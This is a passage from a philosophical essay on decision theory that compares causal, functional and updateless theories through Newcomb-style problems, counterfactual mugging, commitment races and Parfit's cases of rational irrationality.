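This class includes some problems that involve predictors. Suppose an agent plays Newcomb's game repeatedly, and the predictor forecasts each choice only from the agent's earlier ones. Taking one box now costs $1,000 but makes the predictor more likely to fill the box next time. If one-boxing raises that chance by more than 0.1 percentage points, CDT recommends it. Similarly, a follower of CDT may pay a driver in order to build a reputation.

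This stops working if the predictor reasons about the agent instead of consulting her record. Suppose both know there will be five rounds. In the fifth, a follower of CDT will take both boxes, since she has no later prediction to influence. The predictor can work this out, so one-boxing in the fourth round won't get the box filled in the fifth. The same reasoning then applies to the fourth round, and so on back to the first.

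The argument for ignoring such predictors is that deciding is meant to select acts by their effects. On this view, a predictor who reacts to how someone decides interferes with that purpose, much as rewarding people for believing that the sky is green would interfere with the purpose of belief. Yudkowsky replies with a version of Parfit's hitchhiker in which a rescue costs the driver $20 in food and fuel and he hopes for $100 in return. The driver tries to guess what the passenger will do because he wants to know whether he will get his money, not because he has an opinion about rationality. In Yudkowsky's view, even a slight blush that helps the driver guess takes the problem out of CDT's class.

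### What would make one class less arbitrary?

Passing the test on some class of problems is too easy. For example, a theory that always picks the alphabetically first option passes on the class of problems where that option is also the best. We therefore need a reason for choosing a class other than that a favoured theory does well on it.

One possible reason is that a theory does well on a wider range of problems. Yudkowsky imagines an agent called Gloria, who knows which outcome each choice leads to in any decision-determined problem and always makes the choice with the best outcome. Every action-determined problem is also decision-determined, and on action-determined problems she acts as CDT recommends. She also does well in Newcomb's problem, where followers of CDT do badly. Her way of deciding therefore has *problem-class dominance* over CDT, meaning that it does well wherever CDT does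 and also on problems where CDT does poorly.

Dominance gives a causal theorist a reason to look beyond her own class, but breadth can't be the only criterion. We could enlarge Gloria's class by adding problems in which an inspector fines everyone except her, and she still wouldn't want to change. To exclude such problems, we have to rule out payoffs that depend on the agent's decision procedure, and CDT's class also rules these out.

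Another possible reason for stopping at decision-determined problems is that they occur in real life. Yudkowsky argues that CDT miscalculates whenever how others treat an agent depends even slightly on what she is disposed to do, and people do read one another's faces. But he concedes that how readily someone blushes may depend on how she reasons, and that some people wrongly believe themselves trustworthy. The driver then responds to procedures and beliefs as well as choices, and Gloria's method doesn't apply. So realism is a good reason to go beyond action-determined problems, but not to stop at decision-determined ones.

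The boundary may also depend on what a decision theory is for. The essay *coherent care* contrasts an "advice stance" with a "design stance" and argues that the design stance gives a better definition of a decision problem. An adviser takes the perspective of an agent who already faces the boxes, so she can treat their contents as settled. A designer has reason to consider how predictors will respond to the agent she builds, but also how to avoid an inspector's fine for that design, so the design stance alone doesn't exclude problems that reward or penalize an agent for its decision procedure.

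Greene takes a position between these two and considers the consequences of an agent adopting a theory. If the predictor made her forecast before the agent was born, the agent can't affect it by adopting a theory. Greene thinks such a case tests whatever produced the agent, not the agent's own rationality. On this view, some versions of Newcomb's problem are relevant and others aren't, even when their payoffs depend on choices in the same way.

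### Boxes set against a theory

Even if payoffs can't depend on the agent's decision procedure, a problem can still be designed to target a particular theory. *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse 2021) gives a recipe for constructing such a problem for any theory, here called XDT. An agent may take a transparent box containing $1,000 or an opaque box, but not both. The person who sets up the boxes works out what XDT permits in this same problem. She leaves the opaque box empty if XDT permits taking it, and otherwise puts $2,000 in it. The agent knows all this.

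| What XDT permits | Opaque box | A follower of XDT gets | A rival could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | Empty | $0 | $1,000 |
| Either box | Empty | $1,000 or $0 | $1,000 |

In the last case, a follower of XDT can match the rival, but following XDT doesn't guarantee that she will. The boxes are the same for everyone, and the payoff depends only on which one she takes, so nobody needs to predict her choice or find out which theory she follows. Read literally, the problem is action-determined.

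Yudkowsky's definition of Gloria does protect her. If she knew the opaque box was full, she would take it, so it would have been empty. If she knew it was empty, she would leave it, so it would have been full. She therefore can't have the knowledge that the definition gives her, and the problem falls outside her range. The same is true of a CDT follower who is certain what the box contains.

FDT has no such protection. An agent who follows FDT reasons that she would get nothing if her decision function returned "opaque" and $1,000 if it returned "transparent". She therefore takes the transparent box, even though she can correctly infer that the opaque box contains $2,000. If she had heard about the problem a day earlier, she would have preferred to become someone who takes the opaque box. The contents depend on what FDT permits, and FDT would still permit only the transparent box, so the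 opaque box would still contain $2,000 and she would gain $1,000 by changing.

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar game, in which someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. They consider this intuitively unfair. They would rather compare the FDT agent's result with a CDT agent's result in a corresponding game against a copy of the CDT agent. But they don't know how to construct the corresponding game in general, so their notion of fairness remains informal.

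Skalse considers a stricter account of when two agents face the same problem. Followers of XDT and of a rival theory see identical boxes, but if they know which theories they follow, they have different beliefs about what they will do and what they will get. We could say that they face the same problem only if they have the same credences about everything. XDT's followers would then not do worse than anyone else facing the same problem.

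That account would also rule out comparing EDT and CDT by their winnings in Newcomb's problem, except between agents who can't predict their own choices. A follower of EDT who knows her theory can predict that she will one-box and infer that box B is probably full, while a follower of CDT who knows hers can infer that it is probably empty. Because their credences differ before they choose, they would not count as facing the same problem, and the million dollars that the EDT follower usually wins would not show that her theory does better.

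## Do updateless and functional theories endorse themselves?

An agent can want to give up any decision theory if an inspector fines it for following that theory, or if someone fills a box based on which theory it follows. If nobody rewards or penalizes agents for the theory they follow, a short argument suggests that an agent who follows an updateless theory will never want a successor that follows a different one.

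### The argument

The argument is the one that stops Son of CDT from replacing itself. Let *V(s)* be the expected utility of a policy *s* by the agent's prior, meaning her beliefs before she observes anything, and let *b* be the top-scoring policy that she follows. If she hands over to a successor with policy *d* after observing *x*, she acts as she would have under a single policy that she could have adopted at the start, so

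$$V(b\text{, then } d \text{ after } x) \le V(b)$$

and the successor can at best produce a tie.

Suppose the coin in counterfactual mugging has landed tails, and the agent is about to hand over her $100. Someone offers her a pill that would make her follow CDT and keep the money. If her policy were to take the pill on tails, the perfect predictor would have foreseen this and withheld the $10,000 on heads. She judges policies by their expected value before the toss, which is $0 for taking the pill and $4,950 for paying, so she declines.

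The inequality holds for any fixed standpoint, whether a prior or the moment of Son of CDT's creation. It shows only that the agent will be content with her theory, not how well she will do.

She may see followers of another theory earn more and still have no reason to join them. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (Dai, 2023) describes a population in which most agents follow timeless or updateless decision theory, a few follow CDT, and nobody knows who the few are. The agents meet in random pairs and play the Prisoner's Dilemma once. Suppose 10% follow CDT, the rest all run the same decision function, and the payoffs are those of the earlier example. The majority cooperate and average 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, while the followers of CDT defect and average 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. But a member of the majority can't switch alone. If her decision function returned "switch to CDT",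 the whole majority would switch, everyone would defect, and she would get 1.

The argument depends on several assumptions. We can replace a successor by its policy only if nothing else about it affects payoffs, so the problem must be fair and thinking must not reduce payoffs. The inequality compares two scores, so when the agent considers the handover, she must use the same prior, the same utilities and the same way of supposing that she follows a policy as she did when she chose *b*. A best policy must exist, which it doesn't in the case of Eve and her apple, and the agent must be able to find it. The prior doesn't have to be a good one.

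### Theories that take observations as given

Some relatives of FDT do not keep a single prior. MacDermott and colleagues write the updateful and updateless versions of FDT as

$$E\big(U \mid do(D=d),\, \text{Obs}=x\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad E\big(U \mid do(R=r)\big)$$

where *D* is the agent's decision and *R* is her rule for deciding. Both versions use the logical notion of causation. Their paper does not discuss counterfactual mugging, but we can apply the formulas to it.

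Once the agent has seen tails, the first formula includes that observation. Paying is then worth −$100 and refusing is worth nothing, so she refuses. Before the toss, she has observed nothing about the coin, so she would give up any amount under $4,950 to become an agent who pays on tails. Updateful FDT therefore fails to endorse itself, as do CDT, EDT, and any version of timeless decision theory that updates on what the agent sees.

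Scoring whole rules instead of single decisions would not help if she still took tails as given, because the rule "pay on tails" would score −$100. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that an agent who wants to act as she would have bound herself to act must both choose a rule and stop conditioning on her observations.

The kind of agent she becomes depends on what she knows when she changes. If a rumour has convinced her that tails has probability *p*, becoming an agent who pays is worth 10,000(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, which is positive until *p* reaches about 99%. Two agents with the same theory, one of whom heard a more convincing rumour, could therefore build successors that treat the mugger differently.

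A defender of updating might say that a sophisticated chooser is consistent here, because she foresees that she won't pay and so never plans to. One reader made this point in the comments on Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024). Dai answered that such an agent would still turn herself into one who pays, if she could do it before hearing how the coin landed. She doesn't break her plans, but she still prefers another theory to her own. Yudkowsky and Soares's formula for FDT avoids this problem because it doesn't condition on the agent having observed *x*.

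### Learning by thinking

It is fairly clear what it means to rank policies without taking a coin toss into account, but much less clear what it means to do this with something an agent learns by calculation. Suppose the mugger uses the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin and asks for $100 if the digit is odd. An agent who works out that it is odd and includes this in her prior will refuse to pay, as Sandy would after a proof that she had lost her bet on pi.

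To endorse herself in this case, she needs a prior that treats the digit as unknown even after she has calculated it. An agent with such a prior is *logically updateless*. Her prior can't leave out all of mathematics, because she needs arithmetic to score her policies, but if it includes all of mathematics, she refuses to pay. An actual agent has to fix her prior when she knows some theorems and not others, and what she does can depend on when she fixes it. Suppose two agents are alike except that one happened to calculate the digit before fixing her prior. That agent refuses to pay the mugger, the other pays, and neither wants to change. The same thing happens with two versions of Son of CDT created at different times.

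An agent who could list her future situations could easily solve this problem. If she knew that the digit would matter only to the mugger and in a quiz show, she could adopt the policy of calculating it for the quiz and paying the mugger regardless. Yudkowsky replied to Soto that, more generally, an updateless agent has no reason to stay ignorant, because for her, learning is just responding to news in the way her earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said the hard part is deciding which later acts may depend on which information. The earlier self must decide this before she has the information, and agents with different priors will decide differently.

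If an agent learns everything first and then decides what to use, that decision depends on everything she has learned, so she has already given up her earlier standpoint.

Another of Soto's readers proposed a compromise in which an agent ignores observations when ranking policies but updates on calculations. Thinking clearly would then never count against her, and she would still take one box when both are transparent. She would lose to a mugger who used digits of pi, but the reader thought such muggers would be rare and that she could protect herself by making a binding commitment or building another agent. This theory fails the test, because the agent wants a successor that doesn't decide as she does. The reader accepted that, and compared her to a follower of EDT who has to look for ways to bind herself in a world full of transparent boxes.

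Soto had further doubts about the compromise. Philosophers influenced by W. V. Quine deny that there is a sharp line between what we learn by reasoning and by observation. Other agents may also ignore the convention and profit from those who follow it. And an agent who wants to protect herself by binding has to choose the binding act before she has thought much, so she may choose badly.

A fully logically updateless agent, by contrast, would pass the test from the moment she fixed her prior, whenever that was. But nobody has shown which moment to choose. Dai wrote in 2023 that it was unclear how to make even the most obvious version of the idea work.

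### Racing to commit

In some games, a player does better if she hasn't worked out what the other player will do. Soares and Fallenstein take an example from Slepnev, in which a human plays against an agent that follows updateless decision theory and can simulate her completely. Each writes a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The human has heard that the agent is a powerful predictor, so she writes 9 and expects it to foresee this and write 1. The agent does write 1, so she gets $9 and it gets $1.

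Soares and Fallenstein find it uncomfortable that being better at predicting can harm an agent. Once the agent has simulated her, it has no reason to replace itself, because any successor would face the same 9. But if it had committed to always writing 5 before simulating her, and she had known this, her best reply would have been 5. An agent that foresees such games therefore has a reason to commit before it learns too much about the other player.

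Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that this reason applies to all agents who choose purely by expected consequences. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. The first to throw her steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver then does best to swerve. Here "first" means that the other driver learns of her commitment before he makes his own, whichever of them acts earlier. He may learn of it just by working out what she will do. Kokotajlo points out that adopting an updateless theory is like making many commitments at once, so agents who choose purely by expected consequences have an incentive to adopt one as soon as possible.

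The race can end badly. Suppose a driver loses nothing if she dares and the other swerves, 1 if she swerves and the other dares, and 10 if both dare. She thinks that if she waits, the other will commit to daring and she will lose 1. If she commits to daring now, her expected loss is 10(1 − *q*), where *q* is her credence that he will learn of it in time and swerve. Committing is better if *q* is above 0.9. If both drivers start out that confident, both commit and each loses 10.

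Both drivers did very badly, but neither failed the test of self-endorsement. Each followed the policy that her own prior ranked best, and by that prior she would choose it again.

One objection is that clever agents would see the crash coming. Kokotajlo replies that all of them would gain if everyone thought for longer, but each gains by committing before the others, so they commit sooner than they otherwise would. He imagines two artificial agents that each resolve to punish bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, a different formula for dividing the gains from a deal. Years later they meet and go to war over the difference. Kokotajlo isn't certain the problem is big. He says he resolved to be updateless when he first heard of the idea, and is now glad he had no way to commit himself.

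Some of Soto's readers doubted that updateless agents would race. One argued that an agent who calculates her policy is only discovering what it was always going to be, so it makes no difference who finishes first. Soto answered that neither agent knows the result in advance. If each thinks her choice has no bearing on the other's, they have no reason to race. But if an agent thinks that her daring makes the other more likely to swerve, she has a reason to settle on daring before she thinks about him any further.

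Another reader suggested that an updateless agent should not always give way to an opponent who has committed to daring. She should dare often enough to make him wish he had cooperated. In the example, two drivers who toss a coin to decide who swerves each expect −0.5. If she dares with a probability of just over 5% against a committed driver, his expectation falls below −0.5, so he would have done better to agree to the coin toss. Her expectation falls from −1 to about −1.45. The policy is sensible against opponents who work out her response before they commit, but it doesn't help against those who have already committed. Soto adds that an opponent might punish any idea of fairness that differs from his own, much as Kokotajlo's two agents do.

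Soto takes Yudkowsky to expect that sufficiently intelligent agents will find a way to coordinate. Soto thinks intelligence may not be enough, because coordination may get harder as agents become more intelligent. An agent that becomes better at Go will find it easier to beat a human but no easier to beat a copy of itself. Similarly, agents that become better at finding fair agreements also become better at finding ways to get a little more than their share.

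### Keeping a bad prior

Even an agent with no rivals to race against may be stuck with the beliefs she started from. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, study a game of Chicken in which the other driver is a predictor who moves first. Alice sees his move before she makes hers, and her losses are the same as above. A normal predictor foresees her policy and does what is best for himself. He swerves if she would dare whatever he does, and dares if she would swerve in response. A crazy predictor always dares.

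Let *r* be Alice's prior probability that the predictor is crazy. If she always dares, she loses 10 against a crazy predictor and nothing against a normal one, so this policy is worth −10*r*. If she swerves whenever she sees him dare, both kinds of predictor will dare, and the policy is worth −1. She should therefore swerve if *r* is above 1/10.

Suppose *r* is 1%, so Alice adopts the policy of always daring, which she values at −0.1. The predictor dares. A normal predictor would have swerved, so she can be sure this one is crazy, but she drives into him anyway.

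An updateless theorist can defend Alice as he defends the agent who pays the mugger: her policy was a good one if crazy predictors are as rare as she assumes. But suppose half of them are crazy. Then her policy loses 5 on average, while swerving would lose only 1. If someone offered to change her policy, she would still decline, because she judges the offer by her fixed prior, on which the change would make her worse off by 0.9. She therefore passes the test without noticing that her policy is bad.

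One reply is that Alice's prior was too crude. A better prior would allow for the possibility that crazy predictors are common. If she expected to play many times, she could adopt a policy of daring at first and starting to swerve if too many of the early predictors dared. Soto accepts that an updateless agent can choose a policy of learning in this way. But Alice has to decide at the start how she will respond to each result, and normal predictors who foresee her policy may dare in the early rounds so that she starts swerving.

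This reply also assumes that Alice can think of the relevant possibilities, but Macé and colleagues consider agents who have never conceived of some of them. A *closed-minded* updateless agent keeps to her plan when a new possibility occurs to her. This makes her dynamically consistent, but Macé and colleagues think keeping to the plan is clearly undesirable if her prior left out something important, and the plan may not cover her new situation. An *open-minded* updateless agent asks what prior she should have had at the start, given everything she can now conceive of. She then follows the best policy under this revised prior among those consistent with what she has already done.

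Suppose it has never occurred to Alice that a predictor might be crazy until she sees one dare. If she now thinks she should have given the two kinds of predictor equal probability, always daring is worth −5 and swerving is worth −1, so she swerves. She still doesn't treat the dare as evidence about which kind she has met. If her revised prior had made crazy predictors only 5% likely, always daring would have been worth −0.5, and she would have dared.

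Open-mindedness can make an agent exploitable. A normal predictor can dare on purpose to make Alice think of crazy predictors, and she will then swerve and lose 1. He would have swerved for a closed-minded driver. Macé and colleagues show that, in general, an agent can't both follow the policy that her revised prior ranks best and avoid this kind of exploitation. They also define a version that returns to the old policy whenever a revision would make the agent exploitable, but they prefer the version that is sometimes exploitable, because an agent who stands by her revised prior has no good reason to follow a policy that prior ranks lower.

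Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) begins with a different difficulty. An agent pays the counterfactual mugger, and a week later he returns with the same request about the same coin toss. Her prior still gives heads a probability of one half, so she makes the same calculation and pays again. If he came back every week for a year, she would hand over $5,200, while the expected value of paying every time, calculated from her prior, would be $257,400.

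The method of Macé and colleagues wouldn't obviously help her, because she had always known that the coin might land tails, but a broader definition might. The LessWrong wiki's entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which Demski last edited in May 2026, concedes that updateless decision theory in some senses doesn't learn. It describes the open-minded approach as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on the evidence. It doesn't specify which changes to allow, and that choice determines whether the agent ever stops paying.

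Macé and colleagues think an open-minded agent would want to become closed-minded only if being open-minded took more computation, could lead her to beliefs or preferences she doesn't now endorse, or made others treat her differently. For instance, other agents might find a closed-minded policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment. These conditions violate, respectively, the assumptions in the argument for self-endorsement that thinking takes no resources, that the agent's standpoint stays the same, and that her payoffs depend only on her policy.

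So the open-minded theory can fail the test, and a defender who replied to Soto accepted this. If an agent knows of a specific reason why staying open-minded would harm her, the theory can recommend that she stop, but the defender didn't think this counted against it as a standard of rational choice. If she knows of no such reason, it would be arbitrary to assume that open-mindedness will harm her. Soto thinks the proposal helps identify which partial commitments look safe given what we now know, but doesn't remove the conflict between learning and commitment.

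### Caring about oneself in particular

The argument for self-endorsement also requires the agent's utilities to stay the same. According to Dai, updateless decision theory meets this requirement because its utility function assigns a value to a whole world, regardless of which person in that world the agent is. Human beings seem to have *indexical* values, meaning they care about themselves as such. Dai holds that these values are not reflectively consistent.

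Suppose, for example, that a woman learns someone will copy her tonight and that two people, Left and Right, will wake up in the morning. Left will have a button that gives her $100 and takes $300 from Right. Tonight the woman thinks she is equally likely to wake up as either of them, so she values a policy of pressing the button at 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $300, or −$100. She would pay to remove the button. In the morning, Left knows she is Left, and if she cares only about herself, pressing is worth $100 to her. A functional theory can't resolve this conflict on the grounds that the two copies will choose alike, because Right has no button.

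If Left keeps to the ranking of policies she made the night before, she gives up $100 for someone she doesn't care about, and by her present values she would prefer a successor who presses. If she ranks the policies again by her present values, her earlier self would have wanted to bind her to the original ranking. Either way, the selfish agent would at some point choose a different successor.

A defender of updateless theory can reply that the woman's values have changed, like those of Meacham's agent who loves all sentient beings and then comes to care only about money, and that such cases don't count against a theory. This reply is reasonable, but the comparison is not exact. The woman cares about what happens to *her* on both days. Her knowledge of who she is has changed, and an updateless theory is supposed to keep an agent's ranking of policies the same when she learns something.

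A person who refuses to pay the counterfactual mugger could defend herself similarly. She could say that she cares only about the actual world, as Left cares only about Left, so once the coin has landed tails, a prize on heads has no value to her. To persuade her to pay, an updateless theorist would have to argue that she should not have such values. Dai asked what to do about indexical values but gave no answer. By 2023 Dai had mostly stopped working on decision theory, knew of no definitive solution to this problem or to logical updatelessness, and was no longer sure that updateless decision theory was on the right track.

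## Is a theory refuted if it recommends its own abandonment?

CDT recommends that a follower who expects to meet Newcomb's predictor should replace it. Whether this counts against CDT depends on the claim of Yudkowsky and Soares that a correct theory should endorse its own use. Written out in full, their argument runs:

1. If a theory of rational choice is correct, then in fair problems it recommends that agents who care only about outcomes go on deciding by it.
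2. Newcomb's problem is fair, even for an agent who learns about it before the forecast.
3. CDT recommends that such an agent stop deciding by CDT.
4. So there is a fair problem in which CDT does not recommend its own continued use (from 2 and 3).
5. So CDT is not the correct theory (from 1 and 4).

Premise 3 is a calculation, and causal theorists such as Burgess and Joyce accept it. Some causal theorists reject premise 2 because they think the predictor rewards irrationality. But premise 1 is the most important of the three, because a causal theorist who grants that the problem is fair can still ask why a correct theory must recommend its own use.

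Yudkowsky and Soares give two reasons for premise 1. One is that they prefer to reserve the word "rational" for decision procedures that our best theory of normative action endorses. This doesn't establish the premise. If CDT is our best theory, it endorses Son of CDT, so Son of CDT is the rational procedure to have in this sense. A causal theorist can agree and still think CDT is correct.

Their other reason is the principle that if it is rational to commit to an act in advance, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had done so. This principle would be enough to refute CDT even without premise 1. CDT recommends committing to one box on Monday, so by this principle taking one box on Wednesday would be rational, yet CDT implies that it isn't. But philosophers were debating principles of this kind decades before FDT, and one of them had already argued against both the principle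 and premise 1.

### The robber and the drug

On the Self-interest Theory, it is rational to do whatever one expects to be best for oneself. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) defends this theory against the charge that it condemns itself, though he has other objections to it.

Parfit's story of the driver in the desert was originally part of this defence. In his version, the stranded man can't lie convincingly and never does anything he believes will be worse for him, so the driver leaves him there all night. Parfit agrees that the man would be better off if he were trustworthy. But the Self-interest Theory recommends whatever is best for him, and that includes becoming trustworthy if he can. The theory is no more at fault for his night in the desert than a doctor is when a patient who was told to move to a healthier climate stays and dies.

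So the theory doesn't fail by its own standard. It may still seem a defect that it recommends becoming someone who will act irrationally by its own definition. Parfit answers with a case he calls "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery", after the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber breaks into a man's house and orders him to open a safe full of gold. The police are at least fifteen minutes away, and the robber says he will start shooting the man's children in five minutes. If the man hands over the gold, the robber may kill the whole family, because they could identify his car. If the man refuses, the robber may kill a child to show that he means it.

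The man has a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time. He drinks some, and soon he asks the robber to kill his children because he loves them. When the robber tortures him, he says that it is agony and asks for more. Threats can no longer make him open the safe, and he is in no state to note down the robber's number plate, so the robber has less reason to kill him and would do best to leave.

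Suppose the chance that someone in the family will die is 60% if the man hands over the gold, 50% if he refuses, and 10% if he takes the drug, including the risk from what he might do while mad. Any theory that gives weight to his family's survival recommends the drug, though much of what he does afterwards is plainly irrational. Parfit concludes that an acceptable theory can recommend that people make themselves act irrationally by its own standard. He calls this "rational irrationality".

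The case refutes the unrestricted commitment principle, and it would refute premise 1 if that premise covered every problem. But premise 1 covers only fair problems, and this one seems unfair because the robber responds to the man's visible madness. A sane man who had firmly resolved never to open the safe would make the same choice about it, but the robber couldn't tell that he wasn't bluffing, and the sane man would still be a dangerous witness.

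### Dying for a coconut

Parfit has another case that is harder to set aside. Two people share a desert island, and neither can deceive the other. One of them turns himself into a "threat-fulfiller", who carries out his threats even when this is worse for him. He makes the other man his slave by threatening to blow up the island with a bomb. The slave frees himself by becoming a "threat-ignorer", since nobody gains by threatening a man who is certain to ignore the threat. Then the bomber momentarily forgets that the other man has changed, and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The threat-ignorer refuses, though he knows that the threat is real, and they both die.

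Suppose death is worth 0, a slave's life 1 and a free life 100, and becoming a threat-ignorer carries a 1% chance of a fatal lapse. Becoming a threat-ignorer is then worth about 99 and remaining a slave is worth 1, so it was clearly rational for the man to become one. Parfit holds that it was still irrational for him to refuse to give up the coconut, because he knew that refusing would be disastrous for him and better for no one.

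Here the bomber normally responds to what the other man would do when threatened, so the problem is fair. But a functional theorist would reject the verdict. If any exception for lapses would have encouraged more threats, FDT recommends refusing, just as it recommends refusing a blackmailer who has sent her letter by mistake. The case therefore clarifies the disagreement without settling it. Someone who is sure that it is irrational to die over a coconut has a reason to reject the commitment principle even in fair problems, but someone who thinks the refusal is necessary for 99 good outcomes in a hundred has no such reason.

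### Theories that advise against believing them

Sometimes a person can't change his dispositions unless he changes his beliefs. Parfit imagines that lie detectors have become so good that nobody can deceive anyone. People who always do what is best for themselves then can't make agreements that depend on trust. Suppose they can become trustworthy only by coming to believe that it is rational to keep a promise even when doing so is worse for them. According to the Self-interest Theory, this belief is false, but the theory recommends acquiring it, perhaps by paying a hypnotist. The hypnotist would have to make his clients forget the visit, because they couldn't keep the belief if they remembered paying to acquire it.

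If everyone took this advice, nobody would believe the Self-interest Theory any more. Parfit calls such a theory *self-effacing* and denies that this is a defect, because whether a theory is true does not depend on whether believing it does people any good. He concedes that we naturally hope the best theory of rationality would tell us to believe it, and that the truth would otherwise be "depressingly convoluted". But he sees no reason to assume that the truth is simple.

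One might object that a theory of rational choice is supposed to guide people and can't do so if nobody believes it. Parfit can reply that the theory has already guided them. Each person followed it when he went to the hypnotist, and his life went better as a result.

Parfit makes similar claims about consequentialism, the family of moral theories on which everyone ought to do whatever makes the outcome best. In one of his examples, a rescuer who goes west has a one in four chance of saving 100 lives and otherwise saves 20, while a rescuer who goes east is certain to save 30. She ought to go west, because that saves 40 lives on average. Suppose, though, that rescuers who stop to calculate this arrive late and save 15 fewer people, while rescuers trained to head east at once always save 30. If these are the only kinds of training available, a consequentialist should train rescuers not to calculate.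 That is hardly a reason to doubt that saving more lives is better.

That example depends on thinking taking time or effort, but a follower of CDT does badly in Newcomb's problem even if thinking takes neither. Parfit's point about "pure do-gooders", who always try to make outcomes as good as possible, is a closer match. Most human happiness comes from acting on strong desires, such as love for particular people and the wish to work well. Pure do-gooders would seldom act on these desires, so a world full of them might be worse even if each always did the best act available. The harm would come from their disposition and not from any mistake. Similarly, by CDT's standard a two-boxer makes no mistake on Wednesday. She ends up with $1,000 because she is the kind of person who two-boxes, and the predictor could foresee that.

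Few philosophers think that consequentialism is decisively undermined because it might tell people not to think like consequentialists. A critic of CDT who relies on premise 1 therefore has to explain why theories of rational choice should meet a requirement that moral theories needn't. She can say that a decision theory is about how to decide, but so is the Self-interest Theory, and the cases of the robber and the desert driver apply directly to it.

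### From a rational disposition to a rational act

The philosopher David Gauthier drew the opposite conclusion from such cases. On his view, a disposition is rational if a person can expect to do best by having it, and an act is rational if it comes from such a disposition. Someone who benefits from being trustworthy therefore acts rationally when she keeps a promise, even if keeping it leaves her worse off. If this is right, a person who rationally becomes a one-boxer on Monday also acts rationally when she takes one box on Wednesday.

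Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, argues that Gauthier can't say *when* the disposition has to be beneficial without getting into trouble. There are three versions of the view:

| | It is rational to act on a disposition if |
|---|---|
| Version A | one acquired it because one reasonably believed this would make one's life go better |
| Version B | one still has reason to believe that acquiring it made one's life go better |
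| Version C | one has reason to believe that having it is making one's life go better now |

Gauthier began with version A and accepted that the man on the island should refuse to give up the coconut. He later moved to version B, so that nobody has to keep acting on a disposition known to have failed. Parfit then changes the story so that the man would have died long ago if he had not become a threat-ignorer. Acquiring the disposition has made his life go better on the whole, even if it kills him today. Version B therefore still implies that he should refuse, even if a rescue party has just landed on the beach and handing over the coconut would free him.

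Version C avoids this result, because the disposition is now about to kill him. But it doesn't give Gauthier what he wanted, because it can count breaking a promise as rational. Being trustworthy helps a person while she is negotiating an agreement, but when the time comes to keep it, she may do better to lose the disposition just long enough to break her promise in secret. Similarly, in Newcomb's problem, a disposition to take one box is worth having until the predictor makes her forecast, and after that it costs $1,000. Version B therefore supports one-boxing on Wednesday, while version C supports two-boxing, as CDT does.

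Gauthier, who also discussed the robber, held that the man's crazy acts are rational because they persuade the robber to give up. Parfit removes this reason by supposing that the robber saw the man take the drug and knows what it does, so nothing the man does afterwards makes any difference to the robber. The man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, and beats his children because he loves them. Gauthier's view still implies that these acts are rational, since they come from a beneficial disposition, and Parfit finds that very hard to believe.

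This objection seems decisive against Gauthier's view, but it does not apply to FDT. Since the robber would leave whether or not the man burned his manuscripts, burning them only destroys something he values, and FDT advises against it. A functional theorist approves of a sacrifice only when someone else's behaviour depends on whether the agent would make it.

That difference also matters in Gauthier's dispute with the philosopher David Lewis about nuclear deterrence. Both thought it could be rational to form an intention to retaliate, because the intention might prevent an attack. Gauthier inferred that it would be rational to retaliate if deterrence failed, since nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the acts it requires. Lewis denied this. Parfit sides with Lewis, arguing that the policy requires only the intention, and that harmful acts that result from a useful disposition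 are unwelcome side effects. This is convincing if the enemy can detect only intentions. But if the enemy can predict what the agent would actually do, an intention she would later drop won't deter an attack, and it is harder to call the retaliation a mere side effect of the policy.

Parfit credits Shelly Kagan with finding another flaw in Gauthier's original argument. Gauthier started from the Self-interest Theory, argued that it recommends believing his own view instead, and concluded that his view is true. But if the Self-interest Theory is true, Gauthier's view is false, because the two are incompatible. If the Self-interest Theory is false, it doesn't matter what it recommends believing.

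The same dilemma limits what we can infer from CDT's advice on Monday. If CDT is correct, taking one box on Wednesday is irrational, whatever CDT recommended earlier. If CDT is incorrect, its recommendation to become a one-boxer is no evidence that one-boxing is right. This doesn't undermine the five-step argument, which uses CDT's advice only to reject CDT, not to establish a rival. But the advice doesn't support premise 1.

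### The toxin puzzle as a test

The cases of the robber and the coconut involve madness and death, which may distort our judgement. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) describes the milder case that Spohn adapted. A billionaire pays someone a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day, and she would have the money hours before she was due to drink it.

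Suppose a day's illness is as bad for her as losing $1,000. Becoming someone who will drink the toxin is then worth $999,000. By the afternoon, though, drinking can only make her ill. On version B of Gauthier's view, drinking is rational because the intention has made her life go better. On version C, it isn't, because the intention now only harms her. If she accepts version C, she can work this out before midnight, and she won't get the million because she can hardly intend to do what she knows she won't do.

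A follower of CDT is in the same position, unless someone sells her a pill that will make her drink. Taking the pill would be another case of rational irrationality, like the gunman example, because CDT recommends paying any price below $999,000 for it but still counts the drinking as irrational.

The puzzle has a weakness as a test of premise 1, because the billionaire pays for an intention. If one person sincerely intends to drink and then changes her mind, and another never intends to drink, only the first gets the money, even though neither drinks. The payoff depends on a state of mind as well as on what people do or would do, so the problem isn't fair.

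We can make it fair by supposing that the billionaire pays exactly those who would drink with the money already in the bank. But then it is the transparent version of Newcomb's problem in disguise. Add $1,000 to every payoff, and the amounts are the same:

| In the toxin puzzle | In the transparent boxes | Payoff after adding $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Paid, and drinks | B is full, takes one box | $1,000,000 |
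| Paid, and doesn't drink | B is full, takes both | $1,001,000 |
| Not paid, and doesn't drink | B is empty, takes both | $1,000 |
| Not paid, and drinks | B is empty, takes one box | $0 |

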